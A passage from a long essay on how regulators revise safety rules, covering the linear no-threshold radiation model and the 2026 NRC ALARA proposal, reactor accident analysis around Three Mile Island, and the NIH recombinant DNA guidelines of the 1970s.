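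The largest recent analysis is INWORKS, the International Nuclear Workers Study. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported in the BMJ on 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancer. The rate of death from solid cancer rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77 per cent. A career total of 100 milligrays would therefore increase a worker's risk by about 5 per cent, for example from 20 per cent to 21. The regulators' coefficient would raise it to 20.5 per cent. Among workers with less than 100 milligrays, the increase per gray roughly doubled, although the estimate was less precise, and there was no sign of the risk disappearing at low doses.

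INWORKS had no direct records of smoking for most workers, but leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly, so smoking is unlikely to explain all of it. Below about 20 milligrays, the range of estimates included zero. An earlier study of 407,391 workers in 15 countries had a positive result, but according to *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea*, it lost statistical significance once the researchers excluded Canadian workers, whose dose records were uncertain. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) followed 167,003 workers in Britain for an average of 32 years and found a smaller increase of 28 per cent per sievert, with an interval of 6 to 53. Many of the same people are in INWORKS, so the two results are not independent. Together, the worker studies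 make it fairly likely that doses of around 100 mSv spread over a career carry a risk, but they leave its size uncertain by a factor of two or more.

### The evidence against the line

The best contrary evidence comes from Kerala in India, where thorium-rich sands expose some villagers to several times the normal background radiation. Raghu Ram Nair and colleagues followed about 70,000 residents for ten years and reported in 2009 that cancer did not rise with dose, even among people who had accumulated hundreds of milligrays. Their central estimate of the added risk was slightly below zero, but the confidence interval extended to an increase of 46 per cent per gray, which overlaps with the lower part of the INWORKS range. Ten years is also a short time to study cancer. The study is therefore evidence against a steep rise in risk with dose at low dose rates, but it does little to rule out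 a shallow one.

The survivor data also don't all fit a straight line. In 2017 Eric Grant and colleagues found that new cases of solid cancer rose in a straight line with dose among women, but among men the curve bent upwards, with less risk at low doses than a straight line would predict. Biologists have shown that cells repair damaged DNA and can respond differently to small and large doses, which makes strict proportionality a less obvious assumption than it seemed to Muller. These findings don't establish a safe dose, because repair can fail and damaged cells can get past the body's later defences against tumours.

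Evidence for a benefit is much weaker. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes a report of low cancer mortality around the Japanese radon spa of Misasa. When researchers later divided the residents by the radon levels in their homes, they found no difference. The review calls most studies of this kind anecdotal.

The straight-line model could overstate the risk at low doses, but INWORKS suggests that it could also understate it. Even a threshold would not necessarily justify looser rules. The NRC cites a 2020 review of low-dose studies which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv, while the legal limit for American workers is 50 mSv a year.

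### An order to reconsider

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. It aimed to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and directed the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and consider fixed limits instead. *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order claimed LNT and ALARA lacked a "sound scientific basis" and forced plants to protect people from radiation below natural levels.

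The order gave no such instruction to the Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and a programme of privately built test reactors, but the department acted first. In July 2025 its Idaho National Laboratory recommended abolishing every ALARA requirement below the 50 mSv limit for workers. On 9 January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialled a memo ending the department's use of ALARA. *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026) found that the memo rated the change's urgency as "high" for the companies in the test programme.

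It is less clear what the department did next. A week after the memo, a spokesperson denied that anything had changed, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA* (2026). Later that month, NPR (2026) revealed that officials had rewritten the department's internal safety orders over the autumn and winter and shared them with the companies but not with the public. The department then published the orders but said it was still deciding which standards to change. Part of the explanation is that a secretary can rewrite departmental orders without asking anyone outside the department, whereas changing a formal regulation normally requires public notice and comment. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) left its regulation on workers' radiation exposure out of a plan to put expiry dates on its rules, because the government's nuclear accident insurance system relies on it.

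### The proposal of July 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to work in public. In 2015, three petitions had asked it to abandon the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, and it had refused them in 2021. In July 2026 it published a long proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, and reached the same conclusion on the science. It found no accepted replacement for LNT and no scientific basis for a dose below which cancer does not occur, so it rejected the fixed safe limits that the order had asked it to consider.

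It proposed to drop ALARA all the same. Instead of a general duty to keep reducing doses, licensees would have specific duties at set levels. They would have to train workers who expected more than 1 mSv a year and monitor individuals who expected more than 5, both of which existing rules already require. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, go through the other provisions, several of which would permit higher doses:

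| | Existing rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Doses below the limit | As low as reasonably achievable | Set duties at set doses, with cost-benefit tests |
| Worker limit | 50 mSv a year | 50 mSv a year, or up to 100 in one year if the five-year total stays within 250 |
| Public limit | 1 mSv a year, up to 5 with approval | 1 mSv a year, with no fixed cap on approved exceptions |
| Constraint on radioactive emissions | 0.1 mSv a year | 0.25 mSv a year |

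The new scheme still relies on LNT. A plant could decline to add shielding that cost more than a set amount per unit of dose avoided. The proposal's example is $5,200 per person-rem (one rem to one person). At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, a person-rem causes 0.0005 deaths, so the figure values preventing one death at about $10 million. This calculation makes sense only if each small dose carries a proportional risk. The NRC's estimate for the looser emissions constraint relies on the same assumption. Nuclear News reports that the excess risk of fatal cancer over 70 years would rise from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people.

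Public comments on the proposed radiation rule closed on 31 August. A timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 December 2026 for the final rule. By 3 November the NRC had published a final rule on contested licensing hearings under the same executive order, but not the final radiation rule. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* notes that the commission dropped some of its original proposals from the hearings rule, so the radiation rule may change as well.

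### The argument over ALARA

The NRC argues that the word "reasonably" in ALARA no longer limits what licensees do to reduce doses. Licensees feared enforcement and came to treat any available reduction as compulsory, and many spend far more per unit of dose avoided than the NRC's own figure. The commission considered simply restating what ALARA means but decided that the old habits would return. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the main dose limits were staying the same and that designers of new reactors would have a clearer idea of how much shielding they need.

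The industry largely agrees. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has argued for applying ALARA as its creators intended, by weighing costs against benefits. In *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026), Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said plants would keep reducing doses anyway. They have a reason to, since work in areas of higher radiation is slower and more expensive.

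Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, agrees with the NRC about the science but thinks its conclusion does not follow. He argues that if risk is proportional to dose, allowing higher doses means more cancer, and that the purpose is to save the industry money. ALARA already permits trade-offs between cost and dose, so the NRC could improve the guidance. Lyman also objected in March that the NRC had not produced the document that normally sets out the technical basis for a rule, which could leave the rule open to challenge in court. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), written by former staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, calls on the NRC to redo or abandon the changes.

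The effect of dropping ALARA would depend on what has been keeping doses down. In 1990 the ICRP cut its recommended limit for workers to an average of 20 mSv a year. The NRC kept its limit at 50 mSv, partly because American workers already received less than 20. ALARA was in force throughout and may be one reason their doses were that low. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that the United States might need the international limit if it gives up ALARA. Someone who received 50 mSv every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 sieverts, and at 5 per cent per sievert would have an added 10 per cent risk of fatal cancer. At 20 mSv a year the added risk would be 4 per cent. Few workers come near either total today, but the NRC limit alone would allow the higher one.

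The expected savings are small by comparison, which the NRC estimates at $9.53 million a year for the whole industry. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that workers who came to see their jobs as riskier might ask for higher pay, cancelling out the savings. The commission hopes for larger gains from faster reactor development but could not quantify them.

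### A defensible default

LNT has lasted for about seventy years, but it still looks open to change. Contrary evidence exists and has reached the people with the power to act on it. The NRC reviewed the model between 2015 and 2021, and again under a president who had already declared it unsound. It kept the model both times because the alternatives had less support. The survivor data fit a line reasonably well down to about 100 milligrays, and the worker studies also support a line. Below that dose, using the line is a defensible policy choice because the evidence cannot yet show whether the true risk is higher or lower.

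The case for lock-in is stronger for ALARA as plants practise it. Professional training, fear of inspectors and decades of written procedures could turn a duty to keep doses reasonably low into a habit of minimising them, and the high spending per unit of dose is some evidence that they did. Higley told McDermott that a worker who wears a full suit and respirator to avoid a small dose, for example, may suffer heat stress that does more harm than the radiation would have. But most of the evidence for a wider problem comes from the NRC and the companies it regulates.

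Even so, the 2026 proposal is not a correction in the sense used here. In 2021 the NRC defended ALARA by saying that it required only reasonable measures, and the commission concedes in the proposed rule that this description "remains true today". The evidence about low doses had barely changed since then, but the president had ordered the commission to reconsider, as part of a plan to build reactors faster. Some of the complaints about over-caution may be justified, but a correction would need new evidence about the risk. The Million Person Study, which is comparing the doses of more than a million American workers and veterans with their eventual causes of death, could provide some. Zhang quotes Craig Little of the Health Physics Society, a professional body, as saying that the study cannot get steady funding and that $5 million or $10 million would probably complete it. The NRC expects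 the new rule to save the industry about that much in a year or less.

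## Reactor safety before and after Three Mile Island

Most radiation rules deal with the small doses that people receive when a nuclear plant is working normally. A separate set deals with accidents that could melt the fuel and release far more radiation. Until 1979, the American accident rules concentrated on the sudden break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. The accident that melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that year began with a much smaller leak.

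### The worst credible accident

A design-basis accident is one that a plant's designers must plan for. They have to show by calculation that the safety systems would keep the damage within set limits, and a plant that passes counts as safe. They don't have to plan for accidents that the regulator considers too unlikely to be credible. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the loss of outside electricity as an example of a credible event and a meteor strike as one that designers could ignore.

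American regulators had first tried to rely on distance. In the late 1940s a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed that nobody should live within a certain radius of a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

An early safety rule would have required a reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat to be five miles from where people lived. The reactor that partly melted at Three Mile Island produced about 2.8 million kilowatts and would have needed nearly 17 miles, but Harrisburg is about ten miles away. Companies wanted to build near their customers, so regulators came to rely on the containment, a thick building around the reactor meant to hold in any radioactive material.

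In 1966 experts reviewing two large new reactors realised that a melted core might break through the containment. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975, still required containments, but it responded mainly by trying to make emergency cooling so reliable that a core would never melt (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). A clean break in the largest pipe seemed the hardest test of that cooling, because the water would escape within seconds while the fuel kept producing heat from radioactive decay. It was natural to assume that a system that could handle the largest break could handle smaller ones.

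General Electric, which built reactors, argued at the time that the AEC's list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious. It was right about the small mishaps, though it had an interest in the argument because it wanted looser containment requirements in return for better emergency cooling.

### The hearings on emergency cooling

In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor, and much of the water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The AEC issued interim standards, which the Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics challenged. Public hearings began in January 1972, lasted about a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Wellock notes that opponents accused the AEC of stifling a dissenting witness from its own staff.

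The AEC issued its final rule, 10 CFR 50.46, in December 1973. Under the rule, the calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) after a loss of coolant. Above roughly that temperature, the cladding reacts quickly with steam. The reaction produces hydrogen and more heat, and leaves the metal so brittle that it may shatter when cold water arrives. The rule also limits how much of the cladding may oxidise and requires designers to use cautious assumptions.

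Formally, the rule covered small leaks too, since designers had to analyse breaks of different sizes to find the most severe. But the calculations assumed that nobody would switch off the emergency pumps. The hearings mostly addressed whether the water would reach the core after a large break, and even a perfect answer would have been little help in predicting how operators would behave during a small one.

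### What the Reactor Safety Study found

The AEC commissioned the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which undermined the large-break theory, partly because it wanted reassurance. WASH-740, a 1957 report, estimated that a major accident could kill 3,400 people but could not calculate how likely that was. Officials hoped that the new study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would "bury" the old one by confirming their belief that the chance of such an accident was about one in a million a year. The study appeared as a draft in August 1974 and in final form in October 1975.

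WASH-1400 was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant, meaning it estimated how often each kind of accident would happen and how much harm it would do. It used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to its possible causes.

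Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a reactor has a small leak once in 1,000 years and a large break once in 100,000. Either accident melts the core if both emergency pumps fail. Each pump fails one time in 100, so if the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But one time in 1,000 a maintenance crew also leaves shut a valve that both pumps need. The chance of getting no emergency water is then roughly:

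1/10,000 + 1/1,000 = 0.0011

Multiplying the chance of failure by the frequency of each accident gives about one core melt in 900,000 years from small leaks and one in 90 million from large breaks. The rates differ by a factor of a hundred only because small leaks happen more often. The maintenance crew causes ten of every eleven failures, so a third pump would hardly help, but a better check on the valve would.

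Rasmussen's team found something similar in real plants. Their draft estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, or about one melt every 17 years in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems at once. Large pipe breaks mattered less than people had thought. The team also expected most accidents to do less harm than WASH-740 had suggested.

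### Why the study lost standing

The AEC had reason to distrust probabilities. Wellock reports that General Electric once put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion, while independent experts estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000. WASH-1400 was much better work, but its executive summary compared its uncertain estimates with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. The NRC claimed in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

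After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in September 1978 that the study's summary described its contents poorly and that the study greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. But it praised the method, and said the NRC had paid too little attention to small leaks, equipment disturbances and human error.

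On 18 January 1979, ten weeks before the accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. In the same statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC supported wider use of risk assessment and told staff that they could compare accident sequences where the data were good enough, even if they could not trust the absolute numbers. This was a sensible distinction, but *The New York Times* reported the statement under the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study".

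### Davis-Besse

The NRC also had a warning from a working plant. On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost part of the water supply that cooled it. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* records that the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. Coolant escaped through it for about 25 minutes before an operator noticed and closed a second valve behind it.

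The operators were slow to see the leak because they judged the amount of water in the reactor by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system with a cushion of steam at the top. Normally a high level means there is plenty of water. But when coolant escapes through a valve on top of the tank, water can rise into it while steam forms elsewhere in the system. The gauge then shows a full tank even though the reactor is losing water. At Davis-Besse the level went to its maximum, and the operators turned off the emergency pumps. The reactor was new and running at about 9 per cent power, so the fuel survived.

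Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, understood what had nearly happened. According to Devanney's critical blog history, *A Little Background*, Joseph Kelly suggested in November 1977 that the company warn its customers, and a colleague replied that the operators had done the right thing. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who ran the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a stronger memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). He called it a "serious concern" that operators might stop the pumps too early and said that full flow was mandatory until it could make up for the heat. The company did not send its customers this instruction before the accident. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately worked out that a small leak could make the pressuriser gauge misleading, but his warning did not reach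 operators either.

### 28 March 1979

The second reactor at Three Mile Island was another Babcock & Wilcox design. At 4 a.m. a fault stopped the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators, which normally removed heat from the reactor. Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called the fault "extremely small and unimportant". Pressure in the reactor rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the pumps' valves closed, so no water reached the steam generators until an operator found the mistake eight minutes later.

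The relief valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. After two minutes the emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. If the operators had done nothing, those pumps would probably have prevented the accident.

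But the water level in the pressuriser was rising. The operators' training had stressed not letting the tank fill completely, because they would lose the steam cushion that helped control the pressure. Their instructions for a loss of coolant described the pressure and the level falling together, as they would after a large break. Because the level was rising while the pressure fell, they did not recognise the leak. Less than five minutes into the accident, they turned off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to a trickle.

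Water in the reactor began to boil. Steam made the main coolant pumps shake, and by 5.41 the operators had shut them all down to prevent damage. The top of the core was soon uncovered. At 6.22 somebody closed a valve that stopped the leak, but the operators did not restore steady cooling until that evening. About half the core melted, though nobody knew how much until engineers put cameras inside in the 1980s.

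Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, wrote *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. As the title suggests, he thinks it is unfair to blame the operators. His own crew had made the same mistake with the same kind of reactor, which supports his view.

### The Kemeny Commission

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in October 1979 that the basic problems were with people and organisations. Regulators and companies had carefully studied the worst possible equipment failure and concluded that they need not worry much about lesser ones. Large breaks happen so fast that machines must respond automatically, but smaller accidents can develop slowly and depend on how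 operators respond, which the analysis had mostly ignored.

Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, told the commission that people had assumed an operator could only help, so leaving him out of the calculations seemed cautious. Leaving him out is cautious for a large break, when nobody has time to do much, but not for a small leak, when he has time to turn off the pumps.

The Kemeny Commission also found that the NRC collected much information about plant operations but had no systematic way of looking for patterns. Since 1975 the NRC had considered requiring instruments that would help operators diagnose an accident, but the commission found that industry opposition had delayed them. Companies objected partly because the instruments would deal with accidents beyond the design basis, the set of accidents a plant had to be designed to withstand. The theory of risk behind the design basis therefore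 made its own errors harder to notice. The operators' training had met NRC standards that the commission called "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*. The commission wrote that "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety".

### Did the large-break design help anyway?

The best argument for the old approach is that a plant built for the largest break can survive many other accidents. Three Mile Island partly supports this. Engineers had sized the containment to hold the steam from a large break, and it also held when hydrogen burned inside it on the first afternoon. The two million people within 50 miles received an average dose of about 0.01 millisieverts, a tenth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Under the straight-line dose model, that would eventually cause about one death from cancer among them. The commission thought the equipment was good enough that the accident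 would have been minor without the human failures.

But the protection was incomplete. The large pumps that refill a reactor after a big break work only at low pressure, and a reactor with a small leak can stay at high pressure for hours. Emergency cooling also helps little without power. WASH-1400 had identified the loss of all alternating current as an important danger, and in 2011 a tsunami caused that loss at Fukushima, where three cores melted. Designing for large breaks was worthwhile, but regulators were wrong to treat it as nearly sufficient.

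The case for lock-in between 1975 and 1979 is fairly strong. Contrary evidence was available, and some had reached the NRC. Changing course would have meant retraining operators and reopening rules that the AEC had spent two years defending. But four years is not long for a regulator, and the study's numbers were unreliable. The Davis-Besse memos are better evidence of poor communication than of lock-in, since the engineers who understood the danger could not get their own company to warn anyone.

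### What changed, and how fast

The first changes were those that depended least on probabilities. By the end of 1979 the NRC had an office to study operating experience, with Michelson as its first director. The industry had also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve training and share reports of mishaps. Over the next few years plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as boiling in the reactor, without first identifying the type of accident.

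| Change | Year | Years after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| NRC office for operating experience; industry institute for training and sharing reports | 1979 | Less than 1 |
| Rule on reactors that fail to shut down automatically | 1984 | 5 |
| Rule requiring simulator tests for operators | 1987 | 8 |
| Rule on losing all alternating current | 1988 | 9 |
| Policy statement supporting risk assessment in all regulatory matters | 1995 | 16 |
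| Guide to using risk assessment when changing a plant's licence | 1998 | 19 |

After the accident, companies had a strong reason to share reports, since another meltdown anywhere might have closed all their plants, and they could do so without a new rule. Changing regulations took longer. Reactor manufacturers had argued since about 1969 that a failure to shut down was not credible. The NRC did not settle the question until after automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

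Risk assessment was the slowest to be adopted because it had to fit into thousands of pages of rules built on design-basis accidents. Bartel describes how an industry programme also used it in the early 1980s to argue that severe accidents were too unlikely to need new rules. In its 1995 statement, twenty years after WASH-1400, the NRC told staff to use risk assessment as far as the methods and data allowed, but as a complement to the older approach, whose rules remained in place.

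### The proposal to redraw the design basis

The 1973 rule and its 2,200°F limit were still in force in 2026. In 2005 the NRC proposed lighter requirements for the largest breaks because it considered them very unlikely, but it later dropped the idea.

A broader change came on 1 July 2026, when the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing under Executive Order 14300, the same order that led to its radiation proposal. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would for the first time give "design basis event" a general definition, and draft guidance would sort accidents by how often their first step occurs:

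| Frequency of the first step, per reactor per year | Treatment |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Design basis: cautious analysis that relies on specially qualified safety equipment |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Beyond design basis: realistic analysis that may count ordinary equipment |
| Below 1 in a million | Not credible: no analysis unless another rule requires it |

Future applicants would have to use the new definitions, while existing plants could choose to. The rules on failed shutdowns and the loss of all alternating current would stay. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman hoped to put a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

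The NRC guidance owes a good deal to WASH-1400 for the idea of sorting accidents by frequency, but it leaves out the analysis of whole accident sequences, which was part of what made the study useful. It counts only how often the first event in an accident occurs, because estimating whole sequences would usually require a full risk assessment, which the NRC did not want to impose on every applicant. Three Mile Island began with a loss of feedwater, a common event that would fall in the most frequent category. It became dangerous through the combination of a stuck valve, a misleading gauge and operators who turned off the pumps.

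The lower threshold is also hard to check. If an event has never happened in N reactor-years of operation, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its frequency is below about 3/N per reactor-year. American reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which gives a limit of 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000. That limit is too high to rule out even the top category. Showing from experience alone that an event is rarer than one in a million would take 3 million reactor-years. Engineers can draw on other evidence, such as geological records of earthquakes or tests of pipes, but for new designs much of the estimate will come from models.

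The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026), a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC, generally supported the overhaul in its letter of 24 July, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, and called the thresholds workable. It suggested also setting limits on the consequences of accidents in each category, and warned that removing detailed requirements could create new weaknesses. It objected to a statement in the draft guidance that a plant that complies with the existing rules inherently has enough independent layers of protection. The committee accepted this for the large water-cooled reactors that the rules were written for, but saw no clear reason to assume it for new designs with different coolants and little operating history.

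## Recombinant DNA guidelines in the United States

Molecular biologists changed their minds about recombinant DNA much faster than American regulators, who took about twenty years to endorse risk assessment across their reactor rules. In 1974 the biologists stopped some of their own experiments for fear of spreading disease. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued strict safety guidelines, and at the end of 1978 it began to relax them.

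Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Typically, they take a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, from a bacterium and cut it open with an enzyme. They cut DNA from another species, such as a frog, with the same enzyme, and the cut ends stick together. They then put the enlarged loop back into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the bacterium keeps its own thousands of genes and usually gains at most one more, so it does not become half frog.

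### What scientists feared in 1974

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA from a virus that infects *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to warn him that the combined DNA might get into bacteria that could live in people. Berg could not rule this out and postponed that part of the work. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had used a new enzyme to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*.

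In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Baltimore, Boyer and Cohen, published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory, perhaps in a worker's gut, and spread cancer or untreatable infections. They admitted that this was a "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

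SV40 had contaminated some early polio vaccine, and the available information on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. This was a little reassuring, but nobody had studied what a virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Fredrickson (1991) gives the fullest account in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, but he is not a neutral historian because he later issued the guidelines as NIH director.

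Many of the people drafting the rules knew more about DNA than about disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked one panel how many of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. He and a colleague also presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to consider such evidence properly.

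Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, helped break the deadlock by promoting biological containment, which meant working with bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident and the government agencies that might intervene, which made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next day, all but four or five of them voted for a provisional statement. Cohen voted against it, protesting that he had not seen the final wording.

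*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most work resume behind barriers that matched the estimated risk, with protection strictest at the start and adjusted as evidence came in. It described its risk ratings as "interim assignments" and called for research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive in the outside world.

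### The guidelines of 1976

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, which kept organisms in the laboratory, and a level of biological containment, which made them less likely to survive if they got out.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for procedures likely to create a mist of bacteria |
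| P3 | Air flowing into the whole laboratory, so that less can drift out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, with airlocks and showers |
| EK1 | Standard K-12 bacteria |
| EK2 | Weakened K-12, with no more than about one in 100 million surviving outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that researchers had also tested in animals |

If a worker accidentally swallowed a million EK2 bacteria and one in 100 million survived, the expected number of survivors would be 0.01. But ten litres of dense culture can contain about ten trillion bacteria, so at the same survival rate 100,000 would remain alive after a spill. This helps explain why the guidelines generally limited work with harmful products to ten litres.

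Cloning random fragments of monkey or human DNA required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, because the fragments might contain hidden viruses. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant* (Singer, 1977) reports that P4 laboratories were scarce and that nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977. The NIH also told scientists not to clone DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, transfer genes for powerful toxins or release altered organisms into the environment.

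NIH (1976) applied the guidelines to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and expected others to follow them. They were not law, and NIH's main sanction was withholding money. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules, but private companies did not have to.

### Falmouth and the mice

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether *E. coli* K-12 could become dangerous. The strain came from a patient in the 1920s and had been kept in laboratories ever since. It had lost features that help wild *E. coli* settle in the gut, and when volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared within days. A bacterium also needs several traits in combination to cause disease, and researchers who deliberately gave K-12 genes from harmful strains had failed to make it harmful. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the meeting,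 told the NIH that the participants agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

This addressed only half of the original fear, because K-12 might still pass its new genes to a hardier gut bacterium before it died. Some participants thought that Gorbach's summary made the question of gene transfer sound more settled than it was. Stuart Levy of Tufts University later found that weakened strains survived in people at higher levels than researchers had predicted. His tests did not cover transfer to anaerobes, which make up most of the bacteria in the gut.

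The NIH also commissioned a direct test. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put the complete genome of polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into weakened *E. coli*. They gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection and checked whether the mice became infected. Polyoma suited the test because even a small amount of working virus would cause a detectable infection in mice.

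The team also needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was on its own, outside bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective at infecting mice than the whole virus. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA did not become infected.

The main results appeared in *Science* in March 1979. Mice did not become infected when they ate or were injected with live bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA. But some injected preparations containing two copies joined end to end did infect mice. The researchers had cut open the virus's circular DNA to insert it, which disabled a single copy, but two adjacent copies could recombine to form a complete circle.

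This was much better evidence than the bomber counts in the air-raid example, because a harmful gut bacterium would probably have infected the mice. The result made it very unlikely that a laboratory worker would catch a tumour virus by swallowing weakened bacteria. It provided little evidence about wild *E. coli*, other host species, or bacteria engineered to make a toxin or hormone. In *Nature* that December, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned whether the experiments had assessed all the risks, and one member of the NIH's advisory committee thought the polyoma results counted against relaxing the rules.

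Fear of the experiment had also delayed it. In May 1977 a lawsuit on behalf of a child in Frederick, Maryland, tried to stop the test at nearby Fort Detrick, and the NIH agreed to wait until it had completed an environmental impact statement. In *Mack v. Califano*, the judge refused to block the test, noting that the NIH would use a P4 laboratory and EK2 bacteria and that nobody had ever linked polyoma to human disease (Smith, 1978). If the NIH had abandoned the test because of the suspected hazard, it would have had much less evidence about whether the hazard was real.

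### Relaxing the rules

The NIH issued its first major revision on 22 December 1978. It lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the safest classes. Talbot describes a long consultation in which the NIH sent a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing.

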